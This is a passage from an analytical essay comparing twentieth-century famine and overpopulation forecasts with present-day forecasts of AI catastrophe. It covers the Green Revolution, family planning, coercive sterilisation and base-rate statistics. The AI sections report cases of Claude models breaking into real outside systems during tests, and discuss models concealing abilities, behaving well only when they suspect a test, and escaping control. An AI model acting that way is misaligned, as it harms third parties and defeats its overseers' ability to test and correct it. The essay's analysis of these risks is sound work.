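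The books came too late to start the Mexican programme but early enough to influence its expansion, though probably only indirectly. Vogt and Osborn wanted soil conservation and slower population growth, and Vogt feared that more food would lead to more people. The foundation accepted much of their diagnosis but chose to increase food production, the remedy Vogt distrusted. Mao's victory in China in 1949 gave it a more urgent reason to act, and in 1951 its agricultural advisers argued that hungry people in Asia might turn to communism if democracies did not help them.

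The Ford Foundation responded to a much more specific warning. It had paid for village development in India since the early 1950s. In 1959 a team it sponsored reported that India would be 28 million tons short of grain by 1965–66 if output grew no faster. The team recommended concentrating fertiliser, credit and advice in the districts with the most reliable water, and India's government began doing this in seven districts within about two years. In 1960 the Ford and Rockefeller foundations also set up a rice research institute in the Philippines, which released its first high-yielding variety in 1966.

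Earlier warnings of famine therefore influenced Indian policy before 1965. They came from agronomists and officials who wanted to grow more food, whereas the Paddocks thought India was beyond help. The 1959 warning did not avert the predicted shortage in time. In the drought year of 1965–66, the harvest fell 38 million tonnes short of the team's target of 110 million.

In 2003 the economists Robert Evenson and Douglas Gollin modelled a world without the Green Revolution's new crops. They estimated that in 2000, crop yields in developing countries would have been about 20 to 24 per cent lower, and people there would have eaten 13 to 14 per cent fewer calories. World food prices would have been 35 to 66 per cent higher, and tens of millions more small children would have been malnourished.

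This is a great deal of hunger, but it is not what Ehrlich forecast. People in developing countries averaged about 2,680 calories a day in the late 1990s. A 14 per cent cut would have left them about 2,300, still more than the roughly 2,050 of the mid-1960s. Averages can hide famines, and the model can't account for wars or panics. But if average diets would have improved even without the new crops, the crops were probably not the only reason hundreds of millions of people did not starve.

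### Who paid for birth control

The 1948 books had a clearer influence on birth control. Vogt became national director of Planned Parenthood, the main American birth control organisation, in 1951. *Road to Survival* also won over Hugh Moore, a paper-cup manufacturer, who published the pamphlet *The Population Bomb* in 1954 and later let Ehrlich use the title. Moore and his allies lobbied for American aid to family planning programmes abroad, and a 1967 law set aside the first $35 million. Ehrlich's book came out the following year, so it could have helped increase this spending but not start it.

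Over several decades, governments adopted policies to reduce fertility. The American Economic Association reports that 40 countries had explicit policies by 1976. World population growth had already been slowing for several years by then. The next table compares the dates of national programmes with approximate United Nations estimates of births per woman.

| Country | National programme began | 1965 | 1980 | 2000 |
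|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1952 | 5.9 | 4.8 | 3.4 |
| South Korea | 1962 | 5.0 | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| China | early 1970s, after earlier campaigns | 6.6 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| Mexico | 1974 | 6.7 | 4.8 | 2.7 |
| Bangladesh | mid-1970s, after a weaker start | 6.8 | 6.4 | 3.2 |
| Brazil | none, though private clinics operated | 5.7 | 4.1 | 2.3 |

India's family-planning programme ran for more than ten years before births fell much. Brazil, without a national programme, ended up with fewer births per woman than Mexico, which had one. Bangladesh is better evidence that the programmes worked, because its birth rate halved in twenty years while most people were still poor and many women had little schooling.

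### How much family planning lowered births

*Desired fertility and the impact of population policies* (Pritchett, 1994) found that the number of children women said they wanted accounted for 90 per cent of the differences in fertility between countries. The availability of contraception explained little more. Pritchett concluded that women have large families mainly because they want them, so a programme that only supplies contraceptives can't change fertility much.

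The dispute reached the US government, where Lawrence Summers, who had worked on the analysis at the World Bank, was by then a senior Treasury official. Meadows reported that Timothy Wirth, his counterpart at the State Department, asked Summers to take his name off the article, and she thought both men were right.

The figure of 90 per cent is weaker evidence against family planning than it sounds. Suppose women in five countries want two, three, four, five and six children respectively, and all have one more than they want. Desired fertility then accounts for all of the differences in fertility between the countries. Yet a programme that prevented every unwanted birth would lower fertility by one child per woman in every country, and by a third in the country where women want two.

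Knowles, Akin and Guilkey (1994), in *The Impact of Population Policies*, agreed with Pritchett that social and economic change was very important but disputed his conclusion that programmes had little effect. Bongaarts (1994), in *Population Policy Options in the Developing World*, judged that programmes had been partly successful but that spending more on them would have a limited effect. Bongaarts (2020), in *Trends in fertility and fertility preferences in sub-Saharan Africa*, pointed out that arguments like Pritchett's depend on the assumption that programmes don't change how many children people want, though posters, radio campaigns and visits from health workers may change this.

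The best experiment took place in Matlab, a rural area of Bangladesh. From 1977, trained local women in roughly half of 141 villages visited married women at home about once a fortnight. They offered a choice of contraceptives and later more health care for mothers and children. The other villages received the ordinary government services. The economists Shareen Joshi and T. Paul Schultz found that by 1982 fertility was about 15 per cent lower in the visited villages than in the others, and that the gap lasted until 1996.

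The organisers did not assign the villages at random, but they had good records from before the programme, which make it hard to doubt that the programme had a real effect. The size of the effect is easier to dispute, because births also fell steeply in the comparison villages. Those villages had some family planning too, so the experiment measured the effect of a much better service rather than the effect of having any service. Pritchett objected that the visits cost far more per woman than most governments could afford.

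We can use Matlab for a rough estimate. World fertility has fallen from about 5 births per woman in the 1960s to about 2.2. If every country had achieved Matlab's 15 per cent reduction and nothing else had changed, fertility would have fallen by 0.75 births, to 4.25, which is about a quarter of the actual decline.

de Silva and Tenreyro (2017), in *Population control policies and fertility convergence*, credit the programmes with much more, arguing that they were central to the worldwide fall in births. In their account, governments did more than supply contraceptives, because they also ran campaigns that made small families seem normal. de Silva and Tenreyro (2020), in *The Fall in Global Fertility*, tested this with a model in which parents weigh the cost of children, the benefits of schooling and the family size that others expect. Without the campaigns, fertility in the model still falls,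 but much more gradually.

Their explanation fits Bangladesh better than Brazil. It is also hard to test, because governments tend to run such campaigns when attitudes are already changing, so it is difficult to model a campaign's effect separately from the change that prompted it. N-IUSSP's *Fertility transitions in the global South* describes the controversy as ongoing. The programmes probably brought the decline forward by a few years to a few decades, depending on the country.

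We can judge the forecasts for the 1970s without knowing whether the warnings lowered birth rates. The world's birth rate fell from about 34 per thousand in 1968 to about 28 in 1980. If it had stayed at 34, there would have been roughly 150 million more people in 1980 (3 to 4 per cent of the population), most of them small children. Given the harvests of the 1970s, so few extra people could not have caused the famine Ehrlich expected.

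The effect is far larger over longer periods. If the population had kept growing by 2.1 per cent a year since 1970, there would now be about 12 billion people instead of 8.3 billion. Lower birth rates, whatever their cause, have made it much easier to feed everyone in the long term.

### Forced sterilisation in India

Sinding, an American population specialist, describes how some governments imposed policies that were coercive to varying degrees and provoked severe backlashes. India was among the worst cases. During the Emergency, state governments set sterilisation quotas for teachers, police and other officials, who could lose pay if they missed them. Some withheld loans, ration cards or housing from couples with three or more children until one parent was sterilised. In some villages the police rounded up men for sterilisation.

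Doctors in India sterilised about 8 million people in 1976–77, most of them men, which was three times as many as the year before. An official inquiry, the Shah Commission, later recorded 1,774 deaths linked to the operations and more than 500 complaints that unmarried people had been sterilised. Indira Gandhi lost the election of March 1977, partly because of the campaign. Sterilisations dropped below 1 million the following year, so the coercion damaged the voluntary programme as well.

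In *The Population Bomb*, Ehrlich wrote that the United States should have pressed India to adopt a proposal to make sterilisation compulsory for every father of three or more children. The proposal came from Sripati Chandrasekhar, the Indian minister responsible for family planning. Indian states had been paying men to have vasectomies since the 1950s.

Foreign governments and lenders share more of the blame. Johnson used wheat shipments to press India on family planning as well as farming, and McNamara, as head of the World Bank, praised India's efforts when he visited during the Emergency. They acted on a belief in a population crisis that Vogt, Moore and Ehrlich helped to spread. The three writers bear some responsibility for the climate of opinion in which donors praised the campaign, but Indian politicians made the decisions.

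### China's one-child policy

China's one-child policy lasted from 1979–80 to the end of 2015, although from the mid-1980s many rural couples could have a second child if the first was a girl. The worst year was 1983, when doctors carried out about 21 million sterilisations and 14 million abortions, many under pressure or by force. Many parents also aborted female foetuses so that their one permitted child would be a son. By the 2000s nearly 120 boys were born for every 100 girls, compared with a natural ratio of about 105.

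*The Limits to Growth* is linked to this policy through Song Jian, a Chinese missile scientist. Song was an expert in control theory, the mathematics of steering a system such as a rocket towards a target. According to the anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh, he came across the Club of Rome's ideas on a trip to Europe in 1978, and Dutch mathematicians introduced him to work that applied control theory to population.

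Song's model tracked how many people of each age survived each year, and calculated births from the number of women at each age and how many children they had. He treated births per woman as the variable to control and calculated how different rates would change the population over a century. At three children per woman, China would have more than 4 billion people by 2080. At one child, the population would peak at about 1.05 billion and fall to about 370 million. He and his colleagues put the ideal population at 650 to 700 million, based on estimates of food and other resources.

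Governments can't set births per woman the way engineers set a rocket's thrust, and Song's model left out the harm that forcing births down would do to families. Its figures made a one-child limit look technically necessary, and Greenhalgh argues that they led leaders to choose it over a gentler limit of two.

The demographers Wang Feng, Cai Yong and Gu Baochang give Song much less credit. They point out that senior officials were already promoting one child per couple in 1979, before his projections became widely known in early 1980. They argue that his model gave scientific authority to a decision politicians had largely made already. The chronology supports their account of the policy's origin, though Song may have made the policy stricter and harder to challenge.

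The one-child policy also prevented fewer births than the 400 million that officials have claimed. Fertility fell from about 6 children per woman in 1970 to 2.7 in 1979, under an earlier campaign that was itself often coercive, and then to about 1.6 by 2000. Three quarters of the decline came before the one-child policy began. South Korea and Thailand reached similarly low birth rates without such a policy.

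Meadows and colleagues did not recommend any of this, and they bear less responsibility than Ehrlich, who endorsed compulsion in print. But Song took a belief much like theirs to a government that could order people to have fewer children.

### Case by case

The percentages in this table are judgements, based on multiplying the chances of passing the tests of timing, cause and size.

| Forecast | Verdict | Chance that the warning averted it |
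|---|---|---|
| Crookes: too little wheat from the 1930s | *Failed* | Under 5% |
| Crookes: hunger at some later date unless chemists fix nitrogen | *Unresolved* | About 30% |
| Vogt and Osborn: worsening hunger as population outgrows the soil | *Failed* so far as it concerns the 20th century | About 10% |
| The Paddocks and Ehrlich: mass famine in the 1970s | *Failed* | Under 2% |
| Birth control campaigners: rapid population growth continues unless governments act | *Failed* in most countries | About 20% |

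The figures for the Paddocks and Ehrlich are the most certain, because the main responses began before their books came out and births had not fallen enough by 1980 to matter. The figure for the birth control campaigners is much less certain. It should be higher, at least for countries such as Bangladesh, if de Silva and Tenreyro are right about the effect of campaigns on attitudes.

The estimated chance that Crookes's warning prevented the later hunger he predicted is 28 per cent, the product of 90 per cent for timing, 35 per cent for cause and 90 per cent for size. He was right about the problem and the kind of solution, and billions of people now depend on that solution. Cause scores lowest because nobody can say whether chemists would have found it in time without the alarm over nitrate. The estimate would rise considerably if letters or minutes showed that BASF's directors approved the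 work because they feared a food shortage, and it would fall if evidence showed that they considered only profits and the dye market.

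## Whether forecasts of AI catastrophe belong in the same class

Most of the famine and scarcity forecasts failed. People had fewer children, farmers raised yields, and high prices brought out new supplies and substitutes, and the warnings did little to cause these changes. This record is evidence about AI only if warnings of AI catastrophe share whatever made the old forecasts fail. Writers who group the two rarely ask directly whether they do, and their reasons for grouping them differ.

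### Why critics group them

Pessimists Archive bases its case mostly on the forecasters. It presents Ehrlich and Yudkowsky as fatalists who think events are already out of control, and it predicts that Yudkowsky will never name a date by which he would admit he was wrong. It is fair to ask any forecaster for such a date, but one who refuses to give it can still be right.

The article's argument about the technology is better. It disputes Yudkowsky's comparison of people fighting a superhuman AI to a ten-year-old playing chess against a top program. Chess has fixed rules, and a computer can practise by playing itself millions of times, which it cannot do with the real world. The article also expresses doubt that extra intelligence keeps bringing equal returns. A reader commented that returns probably do diminish at some point, but that the important question is whether this happens before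 or after AI becomes dangerous.

Ben Landau-Taylor writes in Palladium that since the First World War, people have expected aerial bombing, fallout, famine, pollution, nuclear winter, global warming and now AI to end civilisation. Each time, he argues, intellectuals show that a disaster is possible in principle, and some then leap to the claim that it will happen soon. The public loses interest after twenty or thirty years. He still thinks people should judge each prediction on its technical merits, so his essay gives more reason to distrust dates for an AI catastrophe than to dismiss the danger.

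Some of his examples are also poor evidence of false alarms. He says the normal operation of industry solved pollution, but adds that wealthy countries made companies clean up. He counts the replacement of ozone-damaging chemicals as a success. Governments phased them out because scientists had warned about them, so that case is much closer to *averted* than to *failed*.

CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, by the security analyst James Lewis, lists AI with famine, the population bomb, peak oil and other panics that he says all proved wrong. One of them is a 2019 warning that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions of people, which he rejects because Covid killed 7 million. That figure covers only confirmed deaths. The World Health Organization estimated about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone, and some estimates for the whole pandemic exceed 20 million. Lewis also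 makes an exception for nuclear war, which he thinks did threaten humanity's existence, so he needs to show that AI is unlike nuclear weapons, which he can't do with a list of failed predictions.

Two other critics are mainly concerned with policy. Lind (2026), in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, argues that AI is a tool with separate uses in medicine, defence, commerce and other fields, so there is no "one" AI to regulate, and existing laws, with some changes, can deal with each use. R Street Institute's *Is AI doomsday another bust?* starts from failed prophecies, including the Maya calendar's supposed end of the world in 2012, and concludes that AI companies should regulate themselves. Neither conclusion depends much on how likely a catastrophe is. But if Lind is right that AI is many separate tools, a single AI taking control becomes harder to imagine.

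Recht objects to how the forecasters use computation to give authority to an exponential curve. He borrows a phrase from Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and politics, who calls such risk assessments "technologies of hubris" because they turn questions about values into technical ones and shut the public out. This objection applies equally to calculations that the risk is tiny.

People who still worry about growth also group the two kinds of warning together, but they think both are right. *Growth mania is fueling dangerous advances in AI* (Otchere, 2026) calls AI risk "the apex of growth mania", and appeared on the website that also publishes defences of World3 and peak oil. *The 100-Year Extinction Panic Is Back, Right on Schedule* describes the fear of AI as one of several current anxieties, alongside climate change, pandemics and a population collapse caused by too few births.

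### Alexander's objection and the best reply to it

In his 2024 post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander asks why one false alarm should count for more than the many worries that proved justified. He lists dangers that did great harm before people took them seriously enough, including tobacco, leaded petrol, OxyContin and the tensions before the First World War. He says anyone arguing from false alarms must first show that they are more common than ignored dangers. He also points out that overpopulation forecasts never claimed that everyone would die.

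Alexander holds his own side to the same standard. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who warns about AI, likes to recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Alexander at first found this persuasive, but later decided that one mistaken sceptic shows as little about AI as one mistaken alarmist.

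The best reply is that a critic could collect every warning of a similar kind, without knowing the outcomes in advance, instead of relying on one example. If nearly all of them had failed, that would be real evidence. Alexander partly accepts this. He compares it to judging a war from a list of advantages. A partisan who searches a hundred categories will always find one where his side is ahead, but a category picked at random is slightly informative. But he thinks we have so much direct evidence about whether a particular thing is dangerous that even a fair sample would add little.

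That is too dismissive for AI, because nobody has direct evidence of how a superhuman system would behave. A fair survey would be more useful here than for coffee or tobacco, but none of the critics has carried one out. Landau-Taylor comes closest, but he selects fears that became popular, so his list would omit a danger that experts dealt with quietly.

### What people are forecasting now

The current dispute began in September 2026, when Coxon resigned from Anthropic. The table lists his claims and some others that people cite.

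| Who | Claim | Probability | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Coxon, September 2026 | Things could be out of control | None given | End of 2027 |
| Jacob Coxon, September 2026 | People building AI believe it could kill everyone | None given | End of the decade |
| Evan Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | More than 10% | About 2036 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI matches the staff of an AI company at research, on the current path | Main prediction | 2027 |
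| Buck Shlegeris, November 2026 | AI that defies its makers' intentions leaves people dead, enslaved or caught up in the resulting wars or epidemics | About 20% | November 2027 |
| Scott Alexander | AI wipes out humanity | 20% to 33% | None |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2023 | Superhuman AI, if anyone builds it, kills everyone | "Most likely" | None |

Coxon's first claim and the full version of Hubinger's come from the R Street Institute article. Coxon's second claim comes from Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, quotes the safety researcher Shlegeris and the AI Futures Project. Pinker collected Alexander's two figures from separate posts.

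Critics don't always repeat these statements accurately. Issues & Insights opens by attributing the quotation "AI can kill us all by the end of the decade" to Coxon. He actually wrote that people building AI believe it "could", as the article reports further down. Most reports of the figure from Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, leave out a reason he gave for it, which is that Anthropic has no plan yet for controlling a superintelligent system and is "not clearly on track" to have one. His estimate should therefore fall if researchers find such a plan.

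Shlegeris's forecast is the easiest to score, because its deadline is a year away and it covers more than extinction. Suppose a sceptic gives the same event a 1 per cent chance, compared with Shlegeris's 20 per cent. A year without the event would favour the sceptic by 0.99 to 0.80, a ratio of about 1.24. If someone repeated the 20 per cent forecast every year for five years and nothing happened, the ratio would grow to 2.9, which is enough to damage a forecaster's reputation. Yudkowsky's forecast is harder to test because, as Landau-Taylor notes, he avoids giving dates. He did once say that children conceived in 2022 had only "a fair chance" of living to see kindergarten, but their survival to that age, in about 2028, would not contradict him.

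### Comparing the two kinds of forecast

| Feature | Famine and scarcity | AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Cause of harm | More people and industry than food, metal or oil can support | Systems that pursue goals people didn't intend and can't stop |
| Severity | Mass death or economic decline | Often human extinction |
| What is growing | Population and consumption | The abilities of AI systems |
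| Least tested step | From more people to mass starvation | From more capable AI to loss of human control |
| Expert disagreement | Largely between ecologists and economists | Within AI research as well as outside it |
| Dates | Often a decade or year, with the word "will" | Usually a probability, sometimes with a deadline |
| What people could measure | Harvests, births, deaths and prices | Test results and misbehaviour so far |

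Forecasts of AI catastrophe most resemble forecasts of overpopulation and resource collapse in their reliance on extrapolated growth. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, argues that each generation of AI has been more intelligent than the last and that this will continue until AI surpasses people. He agrees that progress will eventually level off but sees no reason to think it will stop just below human ability. He also points out that Pinker doubted in 2022 that larger models would overcome failures such as being unable to add one trophy to two, and doubted in 2023 that AI would improve exponentially. The next models could add trophies, and a later one solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow.

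The recent failed forecasts have therefore come from sceptics about AI's abilities. But Ehrlich was also almost exactly right about population growth. His mistake was to predict that it would cause mass starvation. Similarly, Alexander could be right about how fast AI will keep improving and wrong about extinction, which depends on whether people could control or stop such systems.

In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) calls most of the catastrophe scenarios preposterous, starting with an AI that turns human bodies into paperclips. In a passage Alexander quotes, Pinker argues that any intelligent system solves some problems and not others, and can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* adds that an AI running experiments in the world would have to deal with markets, societies and ecosystems that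 react to it, so it could not plan everything in advance. This is a good argument against the idea that an AI could win by pure thought, but it is less reassuring about an AI that can run many experiments, as a company or an army does, and succeed without predicting everything.

Experts disagree about both kinds of forecast, but World3's critics and defenders came largely from separate disciplines, while AI researchers disagree among themselves. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work that made modern AI possible, said that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable". Jerry Kaplan, another long-standing figure in the field, rejects such warnings in an interview with Lehmann (2026), *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*. Knowing the field does not guarantee an accurate forecast, since petroleum geologists made the forecasts of peak oil.

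The number of worried insiders may also exaggerate the evidence. Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, accepts that their warnings are sincere and not just marketing. But he says that practically everyone in AI safety also belongs to the Rationalist movement, a community built around ideas about clear thinking. If so, a hundred of them agreeing amounts to far fewer than a hundred independent judgements. Ball objects that the industry has been allowed to set the terms of the debate, and that journalists assume the people building the technology know best.

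### What tests and audits can show

Ehrlich's readers could check his claims against each year's harvests and death rates. Researchers can measure what existing AI systems can do and how they behave, but nobody can measure the probability that AI will escape human control.

METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 before its release on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no earlier public model had solved. METR judged that progress was roughly on trend and that the model probably could not reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. But METR's tasks were no longer hard enough to establish an upper limit on what Mythos 5 could do.

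Evidence about behaviour is harder to interpret. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and the fourth in a set that this search had missed. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious. This suggests that such break-ins are rare, but it is less reassuring about faults that a model might conceal, because a related model did the checking.

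Anthropic concluded in August that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend, was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that conclusion for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the conclusion was correct as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review but removed nothing from it.

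METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low. It adds that the models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

These findings count against any claim that the models of mid-2026 were about to kill everyone. They are much weaker evidence about Hubinger's or Shlegeris's forecasts, which concern more capable models. If models are safe mainly because their abilities are limited, each improvement weakens that protection. Testing World3 posed the same difficulty, since decades of data from before the predicted turning point could not show whether the turn would come.

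### Does anything correct AI risk as prices corrected scarcity?

Forecasts that metals would run out failed mainly because high prices made it profitable to end the shortage. Forecasts of AI catastrophe would belong fully in the same class only if people had more to gain from reducing the danger as it grew.

Companies have some commercial incentive to make AI safer, because customers don't want an assistant that deletes their files or ignores instructions. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, came partly from AI safety research and also made chatbots useful enough to sell. The R Street Institute relies on incentives like these when it argues for self-regulation. Unmitigated Risk's *History Doesn't Repeat, But It Rhymes* goes further and argues that the forces that produced rapid innovation in farming when people predicted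 famine will produce even faster adaptation to AI. That article is about jobs, where the comparison is reasonable because wages change when skills become scarce.

But customers pay only for the removal of faults they notice. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may have stronger hidden abilities, and may recognise tests more often, than the company believes. A model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test would satisfy customers and earn as much as a safe one. Hiding a fault would therefore bring in as much revenue as removing its cause, even when hiding it is cheaper.

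Much of the harm also falls on people who are not customers, as it did on the organisations that Claude broke into. Suppose that delaying a new model by six months would cost a company $20 billion in profit and lower the chance of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points. If the company is worth $1 trillion and can't lose more than that, the lower risk is worth 0.001 × $1 trillion, or $1 billion, to its shareholders as investors, so they would refuse the delay. If we value each of 8 billion lives at only $1 million, the same reduction in risk is worth $8 trillion to humanity. The company's managers would die too, but a manager who values his own life at $10 million gains only $10,000 from the lower risk, which is unlikely to outweigh the pressure to release.

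Competition makes the problem worse. If rivals will release similar models anyway, a company that delays its own reduces the danger by less than 0.1 points and loses customers, so it is in much the same position as the cod fishers. Anthropic's chief executive wrote in September that "we must slow the pace" of improvement, and several others agreed that the industry should do more about safety. The R Street Institute, which favours voluntary action, concedes that agreeing in public is easier than acting together.

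With AI, prices also have the opposite effect from the one they had with metals. More capable AI is more valuable, and the revenue attracts investment in making it more capable still. People who expect a catastrophe are worried about this growth in capability.

Law can correct some of this. Lind cites Lina Khan, a former head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who points out that the authorities can already charge companies and their chief executives for releasing dangerous products. Such penalties give companies a reason to prevent ordinary accidents, but they only weakly deter a catastrophe whose damage would exceed the company's assets, and nobody could enforce them after human extinction.

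Smaller accidents might do for AI what a rising price did for cobalt, by frightening customers, insurers and governments into acting in time. Whether this works depends on how suddenly AI becomes dangerous. Anthropic warns in its report that a model's abilities and inclinations might change abruptly as models get larger. And if AI takes over AI research in 2027, as the AI Futures Project expects on the current path, there could be little time between a warning and a disaster. If an AI escapes control, there is no reserve comparable to the imported wheat that got India through its drought.

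### Forecasts that describe a plan

AI companies are trying to build the systems that the forecasts describe, whereas nobody in the 1960s was trying to cause a famine. Recht makes this point to argue that the forecasters deserve less credit for their accuracy. He says that scenarios such as *AI 2027* draw on conversations with engineers and speeches by executives, and are "design documents, not forecasts". Predicting that companies with trillions of dollars will reach some of their own targets is not very impressive.

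He is right that this weakens the forecasters' claim to special insight, but it also makes the forecasts of AI's abilities more credible, since a well-funded plan is a better reason to expect something than a curve alone. Population growth resulted from the choices of hundreds of millions of couples, who changed their minds independently, whereas progress in AI depends on a few companies that intend to continue and on the investors who fund them.

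The companies' plans support the forecast that capable AI will be built, but they leave it as uncertain as before whether that AI would cause a disaster. Recht writes that the companies want a machine god to rule the Earth, "either by killing us all or making us pets", but none of them has adopted human extinction as a goal, and Hubinger and Coxon say they fear it. Because the forecast depends on these plans, a small number of people could decide to stop, which was never true of population growth.

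### Which resemblances count

Both the famine forecasts and the AI forecasts extend a growth curve that the evidence supports, then predict a disaster that it supports much less well. This weakness justifies asking people who forecast an AI catastrophe for evidence about loss of control, and trusting their dates for it less than their account of AI's progress. It also justifies caution about drastic policies, given what governments did in the name of preventing overpopulation.

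The resemblance between AI forecasts and scarcity forecasts does not justify expecting AI risk to solve itself, because people gain much less from reducing that risk than they did from relieving scarcity, and competition partly cancels the gain. Extinction would also leave no chance to correct a mistake, whereas a country can recover from a bad harvest.

Dangers that markets did not price are closer precedents, and their outcomes have varied widely. Governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and the layer is recovering. Carbon dioxide is still accumulating almost forty years after governments began to discuss limiting it. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, though historians still argue over how much of that was luck.

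## What each verdict does to a base rate

A forecast counts toward a base rate of catastrophe only if it predicted mass hunger or the collapse of the world economy, its deadline has passed, and any condition the forecaster attached came true. The table applies these tests to the main forecasts. The fifth column shows how likely each verdict is to be right.

| Forecast | Deadline | Event predicted | Verdict | Confidence | Counted |
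|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malthus, 1798 | None | The poor stay poor | *Failed* | Fairly high | No |
| Crookes, 1898 | 1930s | Too little wheat | *Failed* | High | Yes |
| Crookes, 1898 | None | Hunger later, unless chemists fix nitrogen | *Unresolved* | Low | No |
| Hubbert, 1956 | About 1970 | US oil output peaks | Correct until 2018 | High | No |
| Hubbert, 1956 | About 2000 | World oil output peaks | *Failed* | High | No |
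| Von Foerster, 1960 | 2026 | Infinite population, if growth continues as before | Condition not met | High | No |
| The Paddocks, 1967 | 1975 | Mass famine in India and elsewhere | *Failed* | Very high | Yes |
| Ehrlich, 1968 | End of the 1970s | Hundreds of millions starve | *Failed* | Very high | Yes |
| Meadows and colleagues, 1972 | 2072 | Population and industry decline, if growth continues | *Unresolved* | High | No |
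| Ehrlich's bet, 1980 | 1990 | Five metals cost more | *Failed* | High | No |
| Duncan, 2000 | 2030 | Industrial civilisation ends | *Unresolved* | Very high | No |
| Deffeyes, 2006 | 2025 | The world returns to the Stone Age | *Failed* | Very high | Yes |
| Turner, 2014 | About 2015 | Industrial output per person falls sharply as collapse begins | *Failed* | High | Yes |

Five forecasts qualify, and none of the five catastrophes happened.

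Forecasts with no deadline can't go into the count, because they can come true at any time but can never miss. This excludes Malthus's prediction, Crookes's longer-term warning, Jevons's warning about coal, Ehrlich's claim that humanity exceeds what the planet can sustain, and the claim that oil production must peak some day.

The forecasts about oil output and metal prices had dates, but a peak in output or a rise in prices is not a catastrophe. Neither Hubbert's success with American oil nor Ehrlich's lost bet therefore changes the base rate. Counting von Foerster's forecast as a sixth failure would mean ignoring its condition. An infinite population was also never possible, so its absence isn't evidence of how often real dangers materialise.

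### From none in five to a percentage

The raw share of warnings that came true is 0 out of 5, but that doesn't make the next catastrophe impossible. Even if 30 per cent of such warnings came true, all five would fail about one time in six, since 0.7^5 is 0.17.

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a way to estimate a rate from a few cases. Call the unknown rate p, and assume at first that every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. If the rate is p, the chance of seeing no catastrophe in five cases is (1 − p)^5. That is 0.59 for a rate of 10 per cent but only 0.03 for a rate of 50 per cent, so the record favours low rates. The average value of p, with each value weighted by (1 − p)^5, is 1/7, or about 14 per cent. Understanding Uncertainty's *Laplace's law of succession* derives the general rule, which for k catastrophes in n cases is

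(k + 1) / (n + 2)

This is the share we would get by adding one imaginary catastrophe and one imaginary false alarm to the record.

The assumption that all rates are equally likely at the start is a prior, meaning a judgement made before looking at the data. A common alternative, the Jeffreys prior, gives more weight to rates near 0 and near 1. It suits someone who suspects that warnings of a given kind come true either almost never or almost always. Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* gives the resulting formula, which is

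(k + 1/2) / (n + 1)

For none in five, this is 0.5/6, or about 8 per cent.

With no data, both rules put the chance that a warning comes true at 50 per cent, which is generous to people who issue warnings. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* suggests using 1/(n + M + 2) for an event that has not yet happened, where M represents what we knew beforehand. Someone who gave a prediction of catastrophe a 1 per cent chance before seeing any record would set M at 98.

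| Predicted catastrophes, none of which happened | Laplace | Jeffreys | Starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 1% |
| 2 | 25% | 17% | 0.98% |
| 5 | 14% | 8% | 0.95% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

After five cases, the estimates range from under 1 per cent to 14 per cent only because the priors differ. A person who started at 1 per cent has learned almost nothing. It would take roughly a hundred cases for all three people to agree that the rate is about 1 per cent or less.

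Freitas-Groff (2023) met the same problem in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, where the reference class was past inventions that people might have expected to threaten humanity. Using the Jeffreys prior, he estimated the chance that such an invention causes human extinction at between 0.61 and 6.33 per cent, depending on how he grouped the inventions. The lower figure comes from counting 81 inventions and no extinctions. He warns that these results depend heavily on the prior, because nobody has ever observed a human extinction.

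Shendruk compiled a larger sample, a list of about 280 dated doomsday predictions that she thinks is far from complete. If all 280 had failed, Laplace's rule would give a base rate of 1/282, or 0.35 per cent. But in most of them, God was supposed to destroy the world, so this sample is less relevant to AI.

### Five forecasts or two?

Both rules treat the five forecasts as independent, but the Paddocks and Ehrlich predicted much the same famine in the same decade, and the same harvests proved them wrong. Crookes had also expected population to outgrow the grain supply. Turner and Deffeyes both thought that dwindling resources would cripple industry. If we count the three food forecasts as one test and the two resource forecasts as another, the sample shrinks to two. Laplace's rule then gives 1/4, or 25 per cent, and the Jeffreys prior gives 0.5/3, or 17 per cent.

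Statisticians often adjust for overlap of this kind by replacing n with

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

where r is the average correlation between cases. Five cases with a correlation of 0.375 are worth two independent ones. Nobody can measure the correlation between five historical forecasts, so "two" is a judgement, but it is closer to the truth than five.

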